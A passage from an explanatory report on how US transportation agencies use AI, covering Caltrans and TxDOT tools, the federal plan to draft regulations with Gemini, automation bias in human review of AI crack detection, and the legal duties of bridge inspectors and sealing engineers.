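Caltrans first paid for both platforms with money redirected from its existing budget. The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists a request for $16.4 million and seven positions to continue them in 2026–27. The *California State Budget — 2026-27* provides $7.2 million. If an hour of an engineer's time costs $100, the platforms would have to save 72,000 hours to cover that amount. Sixty engineers work only about 108,000 hours a year, so the savings would have to come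 from a much larger group of staff or from preventing crashes.

### Office assistants and manual chatbots

Agencies also use general-purpose assistants for emails, summaries and meeting notes, and usually rely on staff estimates of the time saved. Caltrans valued its trial of Microsoft's Copilot at $40,740, assuming that each use saved six minutes and that an hour of work was worth $30. At those rates, the total represents about 13,600 uses and 1,360 hours. It is unclear from the slides on the trial whether the six minutes allow for time spent correcting Copilot's mistakes.

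*Generative AI and the Future State DOT Workforce* (Moeinaddini, 2025), a review for Caltrans, cites a much larger estimate from Pennsylvania, where 175 state employees reported that ChatGPT saved them about 95 minutes a day. At Caltrans's six minutes per use, that would require about 16 uses a day, so the Pennsylvania employees either used ChatGPT very heavily or saved much more time on each task.

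Moeinaddini expects many jobs to shift from writing documents to reviewing AI drafts, and warns that relying too much on automated systems may weaken an agency's institutional knowledge. This could make the reviews worse over time, because reviewers learn much of what they need to know by writing similar documents themselves.

Texas is building chatbots for more specialised questions. In its January 2026 plan, TxDOT listed four as in progress:

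- an agency-wide chatbot that covers online manuals and the Texas Administrative Code
- one for the handbook used by regional planning organizations
- one for human resources policies
- one for the system that manages construction specifications

TxDOT has also introduced Copilot Studio, which lets staff without programming skills build their own AI agents. If dozens of teams do so, each with its own copy of a manual, someone has to update every copy when the manual changes.

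TxDOT's sample scoring system gives its best risk score to administrative and information-retrieval tasks that don't affect privacy or public safety. The human resources chatbot could meet the safety condition. The specifications chatbot is less likely to, because a wrong concrete strength or barrier type could end up in a construction contract.

Exam-style scores are a limited guide to how well such chatbots work, even with the newest models. An exam question usually supplies the data needed, whereas an agency's chatbot first has to find the right table or edition. The Connecticut study of bridge rankings showed that good explanations are not enough either.

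An agency can get better evidence by testing the chatbot on questions its own staff have asked. It could take 200 questions from old emails and have experienced engineers agree on the answers. The set should include questions whose answers changed in the latest manual, questions that depend on an exception in another chapter, and questions that the manuals don't answer, where the chatbot should respond that it found no answer. If the chatbot gets 190 of the 200 right, its true success rate on similar questions is probably between 91% and 97%.

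The engineers should score the retrieved passages separately from the answers. If the search finds the right passage for only 80% of the questions, the agency should improve the search before it pays for a better language model.

### AI that drafts and reviews design plans

TxDOT is also working with industry on AI that would produce parts of the package contractors bid on, including general notes, construction time estimates and plan sheet annotations. Engineers would review the results. A contractor who finds an error after signing the contract may be entitled to extra payment, so an error here can cost much more than one in an email.

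The same project includes AI that reviews plans. Such software might flag that one sheet shows 400 feet of guardrail while the summary of quantities lists 4,000. As with crack detection, a miss does more harm than a false alarm, so the software is most useful when added to the existing review and riskier when it replaces part of it.

Finished projects are a good way to test the software. When someone finds a mistake in the plans during construction, the agency normally issues a change order, which amends the contract. TxDOT could give the software the original plans and count how many of these known mistakes it flags. If it flagged 60 out of 100, it would be a valuable second check, provided engineers kept looking for the other 40. The test would leave out mistakes that nobody noticed. Caltrans lists error detection in design documents among its future uses of AI, so it could run the same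 test.

### Drafting federal rules with Gemini

In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the U.S. Department of Transportation planned to use its own version of Gemini to write regulations. The department's rules cover the safety of aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains, among many other things. ProPublica based its report on department records and interviews with six staff members.

Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. He told colleagues that Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to draft a rule. "We want good enough," he added, according to meeting notes.

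More than 100 employees watched a demonstration of Gemini in December. The presenter asked the audience for a topic and entered some keywords, and Gemini produced what looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency explains a planned rule and invites public comment. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the regulatory text, the part that goes into the Code of Federal Regulations and that companies must obey.

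Attendees remembered the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. Even if that is right, Gemini would shorten the whole process by much less. Suppose a rule takes 5,000 staff hours, of which 1,000 go into writing and the rest into evidence, economic analysis and consultation. If Gemini did 90% of the writing, it would save 900 hours, or 18% of the total, before subtracting the time staff spent checking its work.

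Staff members objected that writing rules requires expertise in the subject, the statutes and the case law, and that mistakes could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. One worried that the job would become proofreading. Mike Horton, a former acting chief AI officer at the department, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules. The department also had fewer people to check drafts, after a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys.

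Much of this account comes from anonymous staff who disliked the plan, and the department did not respond to ProPublica's request for comment. Its practice may be more cautious than its leaders' remarks suggest. Two technology officials in the administration doubted the department's claim to be leading a wider federal effort, and one called it marketing. But the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule, according to a staff member briefed on it.

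There is a good case for using language models in some of this work. Ascher's essay compares them to junior lawyers and research assistants, who can summarise the literature, set out competing views, look for weaknesses in a proposal and improve the prose. Senior officials have always relied on drafts by fallible subordinates and managed the risk by reviewing them.

Ascher concludes from this comparison that an agency should not generate more text than its staff can properly review, or use a model where checking the answer takes as much work as producing it. A lawyer can check a model's finding that a rule is consistent with one court decision by reading that decision, but to check that the rule is consistent with every relevant decision, the lawyer has to repeat the search. Engineers face the same problem when they want to know whether anything is missing from RSI's digests.

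Public comments are a harder case, because a proposed rule can attract thousands and the agency must respond to the significant ones. Ascher suggests trying a model on the comments from past rulemakings and comparing its summaries with the agency's analysis. This would show how often the model misses an important objection, although agency staff may have missed some too.

In court, an agency's explanation of a rule matters as much as the rule's wording. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) explains that courts can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. Agencies explain their rules in preambles, and the presenter reportedly dismissed most of what goes into them as "word salad". If a preamble cites a crash study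 that doesn't support the claimed benefits, opponents can use that in court. An error in a draft that Gemini writes in 20 minutes could therefore lead a court to strike down a rule that took months to finish.

Ascher also argues that an agency may break the law if its staff only proofread a model's output, even when the text has no obvious errors. The agency itself has to weigh the evidence and take responsibility for the decision. Ascher calls such arguments reasonable but untested. They are probably strongest where officials chose a policy because a model proposed it, and weakest where officials had already made a reasoned choice and used the model to help write it up. A review thorough enough to satisfy a court might take about as much human judgment as an ordinary rulemaking, which would be hard to fit into 30 days.

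The Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* describes several other federal agencies that use or test AI in rulemaking, mainly to manage public comments. It also reports former officials' warnings that courts may overturn the resulting rules. According to Ascher's essay, the Treasury Department has reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents.

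Opposition has grown since January. In May, Skerry (2026), writing for the advocacy group Public Citizen, argued that the federal government should not use AI in rulemaking at all. In July, *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reported growing concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. Jones and Ünel warn in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?* that agencies may become more efficient but less transparent.

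The public can't easily tell which rules the department drafted with Gemini unless the department discloses it. Ascher wants advocates to press for that disclosure, and wants reviewers inside agencies to see the prompts as well as the drafts. A model asked to justify repealing a safety rule will usually do so, and it may also justify keeping the rule if asked. A reviewer who sees only the draft can't tell whether anyone asked for opposing arguments.

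## What human review catches and misses

"Human review" can mean an engineer skimming an AI's finished draft or an inspector examining a whole bridge before opening the software's results. These reviews will catch very different errors, so an agency that relies on review for safety has to specify what the reviewer examines and whether the reviewer sees the software's answer first.

### Four ways to review the same photographs

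In the earlier example, software checks 10,000 bridge photographs, 100 of which show cracks, and flags 90 real cracks and 495 false ones. Staff could review the results in four ways.

| Form of review | What the person examines | Can the person find a crack the software missed? |
|---|---|---|
| Approving every output | All 10,000 photographs, with the software's marks showing | Yes, but the person already knows that the software found nothing there |
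| Checking flags only | The 585 flagged photographs | No |
| Auditing a sample | Some of the photographs that the software passed as clean | Only if the crack is in the sample |
| Judging independently | All 10,000 photographs, before seeing any marks | Yes |

A rule that "a person reviews every output" could mean reviewing 10,000 photographs or 585, depending on whether unflagged photographs count as outputs. Hospitals face a similar choice. According to *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI can replace one of the two radiologists who read each scan, sort the scans by how likely they are to show cancer, or advise a radiologist before a decision.

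On one bridge project in Minnesota, engineers came close to checking only the defects that software had flagged. Collins Engineers inspected the Robert Street Bridge in St. Paul, a concrete arch bridge, for the state's DOT. Drones took more than 57,000 photographs, software marked cracks and flaking concrete, and the engineers loaded the findings onto tablets before they visited. Barritt Lovelace, a vice president at the firm, said its inspectors had gone from discovering many of the defects in the field to "just verifying that they're there". The quotation comes from an article by Oana Crisan, a marketing manager at Bentley Systems, which sells the software. Crisan reports a saving of 20% or more in time on site, but not how many cracks the engineers found that the software had missed, which would show whether they were still searching the rest of the bridge.

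*Bridge Inspection Support Framework Incorporating Human Reliability* proposes a stricter division of work for concrete decks. The software only displays possible cracks, while inspectors still examine the whole deck up close, take the measurements and decide the rating. This saves less time, but inspectors can still find what the software missed.

### How many cracks the software and the inspector both miss

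Suppose a bridge has 100 cracks and the agency acts on any crack that either the software or the inspector reports. The share that gets past both is:

combined miss rate = a × h

If the software misses 10% of cracks, the share that remains undetected after human review depends entirely on how many of those missed cracks the inspector also misses.

| What the inspector does | h | Cracks missed out of 100 |
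|---|---|---|
| Searches everything, and misses 20% regardless of what the software missed | 20% | 2 |
| Searches everything, but struggles with the same hard cracks as the software | 60% | 6 |
| Looks only at what the software flagged | 100% | 10 |

An inspector's overall miss rate doesn't show how many of the software's missed cracks the inspector would also miss. If the software misses 10 of 100 cracks, an inspector who misses 20% overall could miss 2 of those 10 and 18 of the other 90, or 6 of the 10 and 14 of the other 90. To measure this overlap, the agency has to test inspectors on cracks that the software is known to miss. Some overlap is likely, since all 30 inspectors in Purdue's trial missed the same three cracks. Software can also increase the overlap. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a medical review, describes a pathology assistant that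 improved readers' performance overall but led them to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases.

The table also assumes that inspectors never reject a correct flag. If an inspector who looks only at flags wrongly rejects 5% of the 90 correct ones, the total missed rises from 10 to between 14 and 15.

*Artificial Intelligence-Based Assistance System for Visual Inspection of X-ray Scatter Grids* describes an experiment that shows how this can happen. Seven trained testers searched ten images of scatter grids, a component of X-ray machines, and marked 20 critical defects without help. When they looked only at the 214 places that software had flagged, they confirmed 17 and rejected 197. Of the 17, three were new and 14 were defects they had already found unaided. The other six of the original 20 were among the flags they rejected.

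The software had therefore flagged all 20 defects, but the testers dismissed six of them. The researchers suggest the large number of flags caused decision fatigue. The test was small and used the testers' own judgments as the standard. Even so, the testers found fewer defects by checking flags alone than by searching unaided, and the two methods combined found 23.

### Following wrong advice and trusting silence

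Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine flags, or fails to flag, without enough independent checking. It can lead to an error of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, for example by confirming that a shadow is a crack. It can also lead to an error of omission, in which a person overlooks a crack because the software didn't flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of both from older, non-AI automated systems in aviation and monitoring work.

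Omissions are harder to prevent because nothing prompts the reviewer to look. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a presentation on nuclear safety reviews, Stein (2026) warns that reviewers treat the absence of a flag as evidence that nothing is wrong, even when the system could not have detected the problem. For example, a photograph with a crack too fine for the software to detect looks the same on a list of results as a photograph with no crack.

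People can also trust software too little. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using an automated aid. After rejecting 50 shadows in a row that the software flagged as cracks, a reviewer may also reject the next real crack.

### A weld report with seven planted errors

The most relevant experiment is in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (Bertović, 2016). Non-destructive testing means looking for flaws in a part without damaging it. As part of research on the disposal of spent nuclear fuel, Bertović asked 70 trainees in this work to check a supposedly automated report on a weld. Bertović had actually written the report and included seven deliberate errors. The trainees had the original scan images, which showed 36 real flaws, and software for enlarging and measuring them. Two trainees misunderstood the task, which left 68.

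| Planted error | Number in the report | Average number that trainees accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Real flaw left out | 3 | 1.75 |
| Flaw given the wrong size | 2 | 0.97 |
| False alarm | 2 | 1.07 |

The average trainee accepted 3.8 of the seven errors, and every trainee accepted at least one. Trainees overlooked 58% of the flaws that the report had left out, very close to the 60% in the calculation above.

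The trainees' review raised the number of real flaws on the list from 33 to an average of 34. But it also raised the number of wrong sizes from two to nearly five, because about 71% of the trainees changed at least one size that had been correct. Size helps determine how serious a flaw is, so it is unclear whether the reviewed report was better than the original.

Screen recordings of 44 trainees help explain the results. All of them opened every image, but only 39% followed the instruction to measure all 36 flaws. Those who accepted more of the omissions had zoomed in less often. Bertović had told half the trainees that the automated results were "almost always correct" and the other half that they were not always correct, but the wording made no measurable difference. A general warning that AI can make mistakes may therefore do little.

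The participants were trainees working anonymously, and experienced inspectors who sign their reports might check more carefully. Every group had the report, so the experiment can't show how many flaws the trainees would have missed without it.

There is less evidence about bridges. In *Cognitive and behavioral markers for human detection error in AI-assisted bridge inspection*, Dalilian and Nembhard (2024) tracked people's gaze during a simulated drone inspection, with and without AI that was 80% accurate. They identified scanning patterns associated with missed information in each condition. Inspectors who search well without AI may therefore still need separate training to search with it.

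### Evidence from radiologists, factory workers and teachers

Radiologists do similar work when they search images for small, uncommon signs of disease. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

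These figures probably overstate what would happen in a bridge inspection. The radiologists had only the image and a suggestion, while an inspector can clean the steel and look again. The radiologists were also choosing a category on a standard scale, which is closer to giving a bridge a condition rating than to finding a crack. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a suggested rating can sway experts than that experts will overlook visible damage.

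*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 48 Siemens factory workers doing their normal task. Each worker had 35 minutes to judge 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which were defective. Some saw only a quality score from the AI, while others also saw a heatmap highlighting the suspicious area.

| Who decided | Share of defective boards found |
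|---|---|
| AI alone | 92.9% |
| Workers with the score | 82.0% |
| Workers with the score and heatmap | 93.0% |

Workers who saw only the AI's score found an average of about 23 of the 28 defective boards, three fewer than the AI alone. Workers who also saw the heatmap had no such shortfall and were no slower, since they could glance at the highlighted part and see whether a component was missing. They also overruled 97% of the AI's errors, compared with 86% for workers who had only the score.

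The heatmap was less helpful to 113 radiologists who looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays. The AI alone found 71% of the X-rays with lesions, and radiologists found 90% with or without the heatmap. They therefore caught some that the AI missed, but they overruled only 51% of its wrong answers with the heatmap and 58% without it. A highlighted patch of lung is harder to judge than a missing component, and a hairline crack among scratches is probably more like the patch of lung.

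Reviewers can leave an error in place even when the right answer is in front of them. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,339 Greek teachers were asked to check a grade of 5 out of 10. A list beside the student's work identified each answer as right or wrong. When the work deserved an 8, teachers' revised grades were off by an average of 1.4 points if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and by 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. When the work deserved a 2, it made no significant difference whether they thought the 5 came from a colleague or an AI.

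Starting from an existing grade affected teachers more than believing the grade came from an AI, since nearly half of the three-point error remained even when they thought a colleague had given the grade. A bridge inspector who reads the previous condition rating before looking at the beams may face the same problem without any AI.

Motivation also affects the results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The four without it all used experts doing tasks from their own field. Of the nine with it, five used paid online workers with no stake in the task, and the three that used experts on realistic tasks found much weaker effects. Professional inspectors may therefore do better than the worst laboratory results suggest, although those who check hundreds of false alarms a week may not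 be much more motivated than online workers.

### When people with AI do worse than AI alone

The Siemens result with the bare score fits a wider pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. It measured differences in standard deviations so that tasks with different scoring could be compared. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone. In the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of people alone and AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), an earlier analysis by the same researchers, found the same pattern with mostly older kinds of AI.

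A vendor can correctly advertise that inspectors find more cracks with its software, even if the inspectors wrongly reject some of the cracks the software found. An agency therefore needs to test the inspectors alone, the software alone and both together.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the combination, because picking the better of two imperfectly measured scores tends to favour one that was high by luck. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the data, with only limited human checks. Results varied widely between experiments, so the average is little help in predicting the result of any particular inspection.

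This evidence doesn't show that agencies should remove the inspector. In most experiments of this kind, the person and the AI have much the same information, but a bridge inspector can examine steel that the camera didn't capture. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this was only a correlation. On a bridge, the software could measure long cracks in the concrete deck while the inspector spends more time on welds.

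*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports better results for AI that people can question. Working interactively with AI improved people's scores by 16 to 24 percentage points on average, and they gained even on problems that the AI couldn't solve alone. In a separate dataset where the AI only gave advice, people gained nothing on the cases it got wrong. A crack detector's flag is also only advice, and an agency most needs a reviewer when the detector is wrong.

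### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers need enough time, and the amount depends on the form of review. At ten seconds each, 585 flagged photographs take about an hour and a half, and all 10,000 take 28 hours. Comparing a draft with its sources takes far longer. Each Caltrans engineer needed 23 hours for nine drafts. Reviewers with too little time can't complete the check, whether or not time pressure also increases automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes the research on that question as mixed.

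Reviewers also need the original data in a form that makes checking easy. *Trusting the Tool* summarises earlier research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI was easy compared with doing the task alone, and sometimes increased it otherwise. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked AI-suggested figures from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions, and they corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work. If confirming a crack takes one click and rejecting it requires a written reason, reviewers will probably confirm too many cracks.

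Experience helps people disagree with AI, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the AI gave them wrong advice. Someone must also act on the disagreement. Managers in Arkansas had heard concerns about the inspector who missed the Interstate 40 fracture, but did not act on them. A reviewer who doubts a clean result needs the authority to hold up the report or send someone to the bridge without first proving there is a crack.

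Reviewers need to learn when they were wrong. In Bertović's experiment, trainees who noticed their first planted error early accepted fewer errors in total, 2.9 compared with 4.1 for those who noticed later. More careful trainees may simply have noticed sooner, but finding one mistake could plausibly have made people look harder for others.

Reviewers can come to trust an AI tool after a long run without visible mistakes. In 2025, the Ringhals nuclear plant in Sweden began using AI to screen ultrasound scans of the tubes that pass through its reactor lids. In earlier field trials, the AI had flagged about 3% of the data. EPRI Journal (2025), published by the research institute that developed the tool, reports that analysts at first rechecked everything because they didn't trust it. Within several days they were confident that it missed nothing, and at the next shutdown the plant relied on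 it from the start.

Because flaws are so rare, several days of agreement between the AI and the analysts is weak evidence that the AI can find them. If the tubes contained no flaws, software that could never find one would have agreed with the analysts just as well. The plant had better evidence from a blind test on metal samples with known flaws. The AI had to find every flaw before the analysts could begin their part of the test.

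### Planting known cracks

People miss more targets when targets are rare, and AI screening makes them rarer in the photographs it passes. In the running example, one photograph in 100 shows a crack before screening. Among the 9,415 that the software passes, about one in 940 does. Someone reviewing those photographs will see almost only sound steel, and will probably search less carefully as a result.

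Airports deal with this by using software that inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of real bags, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains. Screeners then see threats more often and learn immediately whether they caught them, and the airport can measure each screener's performance.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planting targets also improves the search itself. In the study, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. Adding 50 displays with feedback, most of which contained a T, helped students find more of the rare Ts in the other displays, with no significant increase in false alarms. Students also searched longer before answering that there was no T, for an average of 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8.

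In later experiments, the benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones, so planting cracks at rivet holes might do little to help inspectors find weld cracks. Students looking for letters are also very different from inspectors examining steel, although airport screeners and radiologists too miss more targets when targets are rare.

An agency could take photographs of confirmed cracks, remove the software's marks, and mix them into the supposedly clean photographs that reviewers check. If reviewers find 24 of 30, their true detection rate for such cracks is probably between 63% and 90%. The best cracks to plant are ones the software missed, because the share that reviewers also miss is an estimate of h. Staff must remove the planted photographs before anyone orders a repair.

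### Blind second readings and audits

A second inspector provides the most protection when neither inspector knows what the other found. Bertović recommends withholding the first inspector's results, and even identity, from the second. An inspector called in because someone found a critical defect should not know about that finding either. Bertović also criticises counting a supervisor who watches the inspector or checks the report sheet as a second pair of eyes, because a real second check requires both people to do the inspection.

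Researchers working for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gave similar advice after examiners at two nuclear plants missed flaws present in recorded ultrasound data. They recommended independent double reading, a quiet room and no interruptions. Becker and colleagues report that experiments have had mixed results on whether a second reader helps with rare targets in particular. A second reading also costs about as much as the first.

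Two independent readings also allow an agency to estimate how many cracks both missed:

estimated total = (found by software × found by inspector) ÷ found by both

If the software finds 90 cracks, the inspector finds 80, and 72 of these are the same, the estimated total is 90 × 80 ÷ 72, or 100. Together they found 98, so about two remain. This method works only if the software and the inspector miss cracks independently. If there are 100 cracks but the inspector tends to miss the same hard ones as the software, they might share 76 instead, and the estimated total would be about 95. They would have found 94, so the agency would conclude that about one crack remains when there are actually six.

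Random audits of passed photographs don't depend on that assumption, though a single audit is too small to show much, as in the earlier example of 300 photographs. But if an agency checks 300 passed photographs a month and finds no cracks in a year, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,200 passed photographs contains a visible crack, provided the auditors don't miss any and neither the software nor the bridges have changed much. Checking photographs can't reveal a crack that the camera failed to capture, so some audits should take place on the bridge itself.

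### What a log of overrulings can show

Many agencies could, at almost no cost, start recording how often reviewers overrule the software. That rate is hard to interpret by itself. If reviewers change 2% of an AI's answers, the AI may be right 98% of the time, or the reviewers may be approving most answers without checking them.

An agency that knows roughly how accurate its flags are can spot reviewers who reject far too few or far too many. If 90 of 585 flags are real cracks, a careful reviewer should reject about 85% of them. A reviewer who rejects 20% is confirming hundreds of shadows as cracks, and one who rejects 99% is discarding real cracks. But a plausible rate can hide serious mistakes. The testers of X-ray grids rejected 92% of the flags, close to the share that were false (about 89%), yet their rejections included six of the 23 known defects.

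The log is far more useful if it includes the reviewer's judgment from before the software's answer appeared. The agency can then count how often reviewers abandoned a correct judgment after wrong advice, the measure of automation bias described in *Stuck on Suggestions*. If the software wrongly contradicts an inspector's correct judgment 20 times and the inspector gives in eight times, the rate is 40%. The agency should also count how often the software corrected the inspector, since 15 corrections would outweigh the eight new errors if the errors were equally serious.

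According to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance but doesn't eliminate it. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), people judged images for skin cancer, saw the AI's prediction and then gave a final answer. Their final answers were 67% correct, better than their first answers but worse than the AI alone. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell after they saw its prediction. An agency can limit this by keeping both answers and sending disagreements to a third person, instead of letting the reviewer switch to the AI's answer.

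### Whether inspectors lose the skill to find damage

Reviewers who work only with flagged photographs get little practice at searching. They also rarely see the cracks that the software misses, which are the ones they most need to recognise. If their skill declines, h rises, and so does the combined miss rate, even though the software hasn't changed.

The best evidence on whether using AI weakens people's own skills comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for growths that can become cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a Polish study, compared procedures done without AI before and after clinics introduced it. The share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

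A newer trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The figures below are the share of procedures in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
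|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse after the AI than before it. But the trial can't rule out a substantial loss, because the confidence interval for experienced doctors extends to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in Poland. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

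Both studies probably understate the risk for an inspector who checks only flags. The doctors still steered the camera and watched the whole examination while the AI highlighted possible growths, so they kept practising how to search. New inspectors could be worse off than experienced ones because they might never learn to search an unmarked beam.

To find out whether inspectors' skills change after they start using the software, an agency could test them on steel specimens with known cracks, like Purdue's. Inspectors would search the specimens unaided before the agency introduces the software and again every year or two afterwards. This would give a clearer answer than having them examine some bridges without the software each year, because ordinary bridges have too few cracks to show whether an inspector's skill has changed.

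## What law and professional duty require of the human

An agency can choose how its staff review most AI outputs, but it has less choice over bridge inspections and engineering plans, because laws older than today's AI tools require a qualified person to do or supervise that work. Newer AI rules add approvals, risk assessments and a general requirement for human review, but they rarely specify how many errors reviewers must catch.

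### The inspector who must be at the bridge

The National Bridge Inspection Standards are the federal rules for inspecting highway bridges more than 20 feet long. As of July 2026, *§ 650.313 Inspection procedures* in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, requires a qualified team leader to be at the bridge and take an active part throughout every routine inspection and most other kinds. Under eCFR's *§ 650.305 Definitions*, the inspection report identifies the team leader responsible.

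To lead a bridge inspection team, a licensed professional engineer must also have six months of bridge inspection experience, according to *National Bridge Inspection Standards*, an Aspire article on recent changes to the rules. TxDOT's *Qualifications and Responsibilities of Bridge Inspection Personnel* adds that team leaders must complete 18 hours of refresher training every five years.

The rules are strictest for nonredundant steel tension members, formerly called fracture-critical members. Inspectors must examine these "hands-on", which means from within arm's length. FHWA's *Questions and Answers on the National Bridge Inspection Standards* (2023) explains that the inspector has to get that close to the entire member, including the inside of a hollow beam if there is a way in, to find fatigue cracks while they are small. A drone flight can't replace this inspection, however good the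 crack detector. But the rule can't ensure that the inspector looks carefully, as the missed fracture on the Interstate 40 bridge showed.

Routine inspections allow more use of software. Inspectors can work from the deck or the ground and use drones to see the rest. FHWA says technology may "supplement but not supplant" inspectors and their methods. It notes that a drone can't tap concrete to check whether it is sound, and that an inspector must follow up by hand if photographs show a worrying change.

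That phrase comes from FHWA's answers, which are not legally binding, and doesn't appear in the regulation. The regulation requires the team leader's active participation but doesn't define it. A team leader who spends the visit confirming defects that software has already marked, much as engineers did at the Robert Street Bridge in St. Paul, could argue that this is active participation. The law might then allow a review that finds fewer cracks than a full search.

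Two kinds of bridge inspection don't require a team leader. One follows accidental damage, and the other is a brief check midway between routine inspections that are more than four years apart. The federal bridge rules don't apply to retaining walls, sign supports, noise barriers, guardrails or pavement, so they don't prevent an agency from relying on cameras for those assets.

### When a flagged crack becomes a finding

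A critical finding is a defect that requires immediate action to keep the public safe. If a critical finding fully or partly closes a bridge on the National Highway System, the state must notify FHWA within 24 hours of discovering the defect. The same deadline applies if inspectors rate the nonredundant steel members of a bridge on that system 3 or lower. The state then reports on the problem every month until it is resolved. It must immediately close any bridge that meets its own criteria for closure, and any bridge that can't safely carry three tons.

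The regulation doesn't define "discovery", which matters when software screens photographs before people see them. If a detector flags a broken girder on Friday evening and an engineer doesn't open the photograph until Tuesday, the agency could argue that it discovered the fracture on Tuesday and reported it on time, even though traffic had crossed the bridge all weekend. An agency that uses such software should therefore set a deadline for opening flags on critical steel and assign someone to meet it.

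The rules also require quality reviews by someone other than the author of the inspection report or calculation. A reviewer at a desk can notice that a rating doesn't match the photographs, but is unlikely to find a crack that appears in neither the report nor the photographs. States must also plan reviews of inspection teams in the field, and these reviews could include a second search of the same steel.

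FHWA checks every state's bridge inspection program each year. Its *National Bridge Inspection Program (NBIP) Metrics* (2026) sets out how reviewers grade each part of a program, from compliant to non-compliant, and requires them to examine each one more closely at least once every five years. A state has 45 days to correct a violation or submit a plan to correct it. In these reviews, FHWA assesses whether the state follows the standards, not what share of cracks its inspectors find. This helps explain how FHWA could find no compliance problems in Arkansas after inspectors had missed a two-foot crack.

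### What an engineer's seal promises

A professional engineer, or someone the engineer directly supervises, must calculate how much weight a bridge can carry. State licensing laws extend a similar duty to other engineering work. Engineers stamp their plans with a personal seal, which, under the Texas Administrative Code's *Sealing Procedures*, assures users that the named engineer performed or directly supervised the work. Before sealing any work, an engineer must directly control and personally supervise it, which is called responsible charge.

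In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) considered the case of an engineer who used new AI drafting software to design changes to groundwater infrastructure, gave the plans a cursory review and sealed them. The client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The board concluded that using the software was acceptable, but that sealing its output without maintaining responsible charge was unethical.

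A more careful final check would have caught the mistakes, but might not have been enough. NSPE's definition requires the engineer to be involved from conception to completion. Reviewing documents only after someone else has prepared them does not meet it. The board compares AI to an engineering intern. The engineer should set the constraints, challenge the recommendations and understand the result before accepting it.

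The board is less consistent on disclosure. In its discussion, it finds that AI shaped the documents so much that the engineer should have disclosed it, but it concludes that the engineer had no obligation to tell the client unless the contract required it. A DOT that wants to know which plans its consultants drafted with AI should therefore include a disclosure requirement in the contract.

NSPE is a professional society, but state boards can discipline engineers. Penalties in North Carolina include restricting an engineer's area of practice and requiring another examination, according to *Ethics Program* (2026), a presentation on the state DOT's website.

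State boards differ in how much they ask of engineers who use AI. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors treated AI like any other software in its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) and saw no need for a new rule. Engineers may use AI for work they are already competent to do, but they should check that the output is complete and accurate, and they are responsible for whatever they seal.

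The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors goes further in its 2025 guidelines on AI. Engineers must oversee all the data that goes into the AI, keep records of inputs and outputs, and be able to reproduce the output without any AI program.

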